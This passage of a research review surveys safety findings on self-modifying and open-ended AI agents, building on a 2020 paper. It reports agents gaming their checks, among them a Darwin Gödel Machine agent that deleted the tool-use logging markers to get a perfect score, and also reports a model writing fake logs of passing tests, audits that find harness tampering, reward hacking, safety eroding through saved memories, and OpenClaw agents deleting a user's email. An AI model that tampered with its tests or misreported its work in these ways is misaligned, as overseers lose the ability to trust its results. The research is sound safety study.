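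This experiment gets closest to the new difficulty that Shah identified in his review, because it removes the problem of stating the goal. Success would therefore leave the specification problem unsolved, since a designer who can't turn "beneficial" into a formula would still have no goal to give the controller. Failure would be harder to interpret. The search might be uncontrollable, or the controller might have had too little training, which is a real possibility because each attempt requires a complete run of the search.

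Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed a simpler version without a controller, in which researchers would vary the selection pressures and environments widely and look for settings that reliably change the outcome. They thought earlier artificial-life work on how morality emerges might offer hints about what produces cooperative and friendly agents. Such experiments could also test the ideas about gentle and violent artificial worlds from the 2017 and 2019 essays.

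### Finding the good without trying the bad

Ecoffet and colleagues also wanted benchmarks, standard problems on which researchers can compare methods, although they knew that people tend to tailor their methods to whatever a benchmark measures. One benchmark would test selective discovery, their term for finding desirable solutions without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. They suggested using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution in each niche. It would receive one list of niches to fill with high-scoring solutions and another list of niches in which it must never discover a solution.

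In a hypothetical search for ways to move a robot arm, ten bands of speed and ten of force make 100 niches. The designer wants good solutions in 20 niches of moderate speed and force and is indifferent to 75 others. The designer forbids the remaining five, which combine high speed with high force, because an arm moving that way could injure someone.

Ordinary MAP-Elites breeds from any filled niche, so it will probably reach the forbidden corner eventually. A more cautious version could avoid breeding from niches near that corner. Suppose the ordinary version fills the 20 wanted niches after 40,000 evaluations and finds 12 forbidden high scorers along the way, while the cautious one takes 100,000 evaluations and finds none. In this invented case, the safer search needs two and a half times as many evaluations. The difference would be larger if the best route to a wanted niche ran past the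 forbidden ones.

The risk of a violation can be above zero even if testing finds none. If the chance of a violation in one complete run is p, the chance of n independent runs without any is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. After 300 runs without a violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% per run. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such runs.

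The 100,000 evaluations within one run are not independent trials, because each candidate descends from earlier ones and the search keeps changing where it looks. They therefore don't show that the risk is below 0.003% per evaluation. The search may spend 100,000 evaluations far from the forbidden corner and then discover a solution next to it, whose offspring are much more dangerous than any earlier candidate. Even the bound based on complete runs applies only to runs of the same length with the same settings, so it doesn't cover a search that continues indefinitely.

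Outside simulation, the search faces another obstacle. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quality-Diversity Optimization* that the algorithm has to evaluate a candidate to determine its niche. With a real robot arm, that may be too late to prevent harm. A safe search would need to predict the niche beforehand. Kumar and colleagues tried something similar in Core War, predicting from a program's code alone how well it would do against a range of opponents. Their predictor explained about 46% of the variation, which could save a lot of simulation time but is far from accurate enough to keep out every dangerous candidate.

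Researchers have added constraints to this family of algorithms. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes a version of MAP-Elites that keeps two populations in each niche, one that meets the constraints and one that doesn't. Keeping solutions that violate the constraints is reasonable when generating game levels, where unplayable levels do no harm, but selective discovery is meant to prevent it. Nobody seems to have published results on the forbidden-niche benchmark. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues cited the 2020 paper among earlier work that had "briefly raised safety concerns", but still called the risks underexplored and listed empirical evaluation among the research needed.

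Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested an easier benchmark, in which novelty search has to find as many different behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall.

### Human guidance, interpretability and the move to reality

People could also guide a search directly by choosing which candidates reproduce, changing the incentives during a run, or stopping a harmful agent. In an earlier experiment, combining novelty search with human choices had made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to know whether human guidance could also make the results safer. Because human attention is limited, they suggested training a model of people's preferences to make most of the choices.

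Later work developed both ideas for design tasks. *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) uses learned preferences to steer the search, and *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) lets a user guide it. Hughes and colleagues take the same idea further and propose using language models to judge what is interesting. But safety is harder to learn than a designer's taste, because people can see whether they like a design, while a dangerous agent may look fine until conditions change.

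Understanding how an agent works might reveal such dangers earlier. Most interpretability methods in 2020 needed manual analysis and suited particular kinds of neural network. If a search invents its own architectures, researchers may have to start again with each one, and Ecoffet and colleagues noted that neuroscientists still haven't reverse-engineered the brain, even though they have been studying a single design. They called for methods that analyse new architectures automatically and suggested first trying existing methods on agents from the open-ended searches of the time. The shift to language models changes this problem, because systems like *Digital Red Queen* produce code, which people can read. However, the modest success of Kumar and colleagues' predictor suggests that it can still be hard to tell from the code what it will do.

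The last proposal concerns agents that learn in simulation and then fail in the real world. Testing this with robots is slow and expensive, especially when someone has to build the obstacle courses that the search generates. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped that someone would publish a standard robot set-up for others to copy. As a cheaper substitute, they proposed using two simulators, a crude one for training and a more accurate one to stand in for reality. With POET, a researcher could train the walkers as usual, then change physical constants such as gravity or friction and see which walkers still cross their courses. This would expose walkers that rely on quirks of the first simulator, but not those that rely on errors both simulators share.

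Ecoffet and colleagues expected many of the near-term risks to come from this transfer, because in 2020 it was too expensive to run an open-ended search in the real world. That assumption no longer holds, since the OpenClaw agents that deleted a user's email and rewrote their own instructions were working with real accounts and files. For systems like these, a closer equivalent of the two-simulator test would be to check whether an agent behaves the same way in a copy of someone's inbox as in the real one.

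## What experiments on self-modifying agents have found

The OpenClaw agent that reportedly added instructions to its own configuration file is a simple self-modifying agent. Others rewrite their code, build their own tools or retrain the language model they run on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Experiments on them provide measurements that were not available when the 2020 paper was written.

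### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Clune is one of the paper's two senior authors, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

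The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The language model itself never changes. Each iteration has four steps:

- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scorers with few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance.
- The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
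- The new agent attempts 10 programming problems, then 50 more if it can edit code, and another 140 if it is among the best so far.
- If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent with a low score can therefore still enter the archive, but it is less likely to become a parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

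After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Its changes included more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a problem before choosing one. The result is dated because the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models need less elaborate programs around them on such benchmarks. But the same agent also improved on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, where it scored 28.9% compared with the first agent's 14.2%.

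Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits an agent's effect on the host computer, with time limits and restricted network access. The agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, and recorded every change so they could trace or undo it. They did not use the agents for real software development. They reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

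### A perfect score without solving the problem

The researchers did find cheating when they gave the system a different goal. When its context grew very long, the language model sometimes reported using tools that it had not used. In one case it wrote a log showing that six tests had passed, though it had run none of them. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these fake logs stayed in the model's context, so it later treated its code as tested.

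Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to evolve agents that don't hallucinate tool use. They ran the system for 150 iterations and tested each agent on only three programming tasks, because an agent that hallucinates tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding hallucination. If the check found no hallucination, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools whenever it called the model. Its final score, out of 2.0, was the average over the three tasks.

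The check relied on markers that the agent's program wrote into the log whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0, or five of the six possible points, by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried various remedies, such as deleting the model's claims about tools that had not run. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect hallucinations even though the agent had done nothing to prevent them.

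Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this objective hacking. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and report that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see it. The agent could still cheat with the code hidden because its own program produced the evidence that the check used. Sakana AI says the record of code changes let the developers catch the hack. If they had not intervened, the perfect score would have made the cheating agent a favoured parent.

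This is a clear gap between an ideal objective (agents that really use their tools) and an explicit incentive (a score based on markers). But the score was fixed, and a directed search for a high score could have found the same trick, so this is an ordinary specification failure, like the robot vacuum that punctures its own bag. The experiment therefore doesn't settle Shah's objection that open-ended search makes familiar problems harder without adding a new kind of problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that a truly open-ended process would not be tied to a single objective.

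Some later systems rely less on a fixed score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) treats a fixed score as a weakness that invites reward hacking, and lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. A new evaluator must pass a check against known correct answers before it replaces the old one. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) does not use task scores to decide which changes to keep. Its agents inspect one another's modifications and combine the compatible ones. Comparing how often agents cheat with fixed scores, evolving scores and no scores would test Shah's objection more directly.

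### Letting agents change how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents* (March 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made that procedure editable too. Each hyperagent has one part that performs tasks and another that rewrites both parts. They used hyperagents for programming and other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot.

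The agents became better at improving agents, and this skill carried over to a new subject. The experimenters took improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and used them to improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Median accuracy rose from zero to 63% within 50 iterations, while it stayed at zero with the original procedure. The zeros overstate the difference, because the original grading agent failed to give its answers in the required format.

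Without being told to keep records, the agents built tools to track their performance and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts. In one run, a version accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. An agent's own diagnostic code detected the bias, and a later version reached 63% accuracy.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times. On paper review, the best agents had a median accuracy of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 75%. Without an archive, the median was zero, but the interval extended to 56%, so at least one run scored far above the median. These figures show the spread in scores but not how often the runs differed in behaviour, such as whether the agents gamed the evaluation.

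In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially chose at random. In all five runs, they soon wrote variants of the same textbook method, which gives a bonus to options that the search has rarely tried. As with the evolved Core War programs, this regularity may come from the language model more than from the search. Because each run began from the start, comparing them can't show when an outcome became likely. Forking a run partway through could show this.

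The safety section of *Hyperagents* lists precautions similar to the earlier system's. The experimenters also hid the final test tasks from the agents, though they note that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming its training score. In the main experiments they kept evaluation and parent selection fixed, partly for safety. They worry that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that sandboxes and controlled tests may not be enough as the systems grow more capable. They also expect safety to depend increasingly on the quality of the evaluation. For example, an agent that learns from past acceptance decisions will reproduce the reviewers' biases. These concerns are reasonable, but the section includes no measurements of them.

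### How often agents tamper with their own tests

Both teams released records of their runs, which let outsiders look for cheating. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model examine the code changes. They count a change as tampering if it breaks a rule that protects the integrity of the process, for example by recording a different score from the one the test produced. This applies whatever the agent intended and whether or not the change helped it.

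The auditor reported tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of the hyperagents'. Selection did not remove it, and the final best agents contained an average of 3.5 and 5.2 such changes respectively, some from the first ten iterations of runs lasting 80 to 100.

These percentages are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted pairs of edits, one tampered and one harmless, in real code changes. The auditor found 74.9% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of edits in an iteration. With ten harmless edits and independent errors, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because the planted harmless edits closely matched the tampered ones and were probably harder to judge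 than ordinary code. The auditor also flagged only 18.3% of iterations in AFlow, a system that optimises the sequence of steps an agent follows, so it doesn't flag everything. Tampering is probably common in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents, but the audit can't measure its frequency precisely.

Cheating became less common in another system. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-day search that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven. The agent received a public score while working on a task, but the system chose between versions of the agent by their scores on hidden data.

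The experimenters then had the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, a type of task that had played no part in the selection. They inserted the resulting programs into real training jobs to see how much of the measured speed-up remained. By this test, the first agent hacked its reward in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and an agent that human engineers had developed over two years in 39%. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited.

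Srikanth and colleagues could not identify what caused this improvement. If hidden scores did, they would be an easy safeguard to add. The difference is about nine cases, all from one line of descent. The final agent adds to its code-writing prompts a reminder that hidden data will determine the score, which might explain part of the change. The system always built on the best agent so far, so it was closer to directed search than the Darwin Gödel Machine was.

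### Losing safety while learning something else

An agent can also become less safe as it gets better at its job, even without cheating. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested what happens when an agent changes its language model, memory, tools or workflow (the steps it follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench three times and saved the strategies it learned. In the workflow experiment, AFlow optimised an agent for 20 iterations on another programming benchmark. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code, and afterwards tried adding a short instruction to reduce the damage.

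| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The optimised workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which can do more damage when the request is harmful. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety in this step did not restore the original level of safety. Nor did telling the agent in the memory experiment to treat its memories as references and decide for itself.

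Language models that trained on tasks they generated themselves also gradually became less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before it trained on its own tasks.

The tool experiments had no comparable starting point. In 25 test cases, agents could build a tool for an innocent task and then reuse it where security mattered. Averaged over eight language models, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. Agents were also bad at rejecting outside software with hidden malicious code. The most cautious model rejected it 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when prompted to assess its safety.

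Another result suggests chance events can matter. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. Forking the run just before that refund would show whether the agent would have gone wrong anyway.

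Saved memories also make the model's input longer, which might weaken safety regardless of what they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, controlled for this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In a web-browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without memories, 51% with them, and 38% with the extra instructions. So the content of the memories was responsible, even though they came only from harmless tasks. All seven models tested became less safe with memories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent learns from memories of successful work how to get things done but not when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

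A more thorough safeguard worked better in a harsher test. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks with harmless ones while agents were saving reusable procedures. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe procedures, and in 15 of them the harm carried over to harmless tasks in a new session. For OpenClaw, checking each procedure both when the agent saved it and when it was reused cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

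In Shao and colleagues' memory and workflow experiments, agents became less safe even though nobody selected for unsafe behaviour. Safety was part of the ideal objective, but the explicit incentives did not include it, as Ecoffet and colleagues had feared. However, the agents were improving on fixed programming benchmarks, so the loss of safety did not require open-endedness.

### How much of this work builds on the 2020 paper

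Clune co-wrote the two papers most directly linked to the 2020 paper, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*. Both cite it in their safety discussions alongside other general warnings, but neither carries out the fork test or trains a controller to steer the search.

Shao and colleagues, a separate group based mainly in Shanghai, engage with the 2020 paper more closely. They cite it for the tension between creativity and control, and present their measurements as evidence to complement such conceptual work. Zhao and colleagues cite it only in a list of works on the risks of unintended behaviour.

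Wang and colleagues don't cite the 2020 paper. They audited three systems that Clune helped to create (the Darwin Gödel Machine, the hyperagents and an earlier search for agent designs), but they drew their ideas from research on reward tampering, in which an AI interferes with the process that scores it. They independently reached a similar concern, that a search can reward agents for something other than what its designer wanted.
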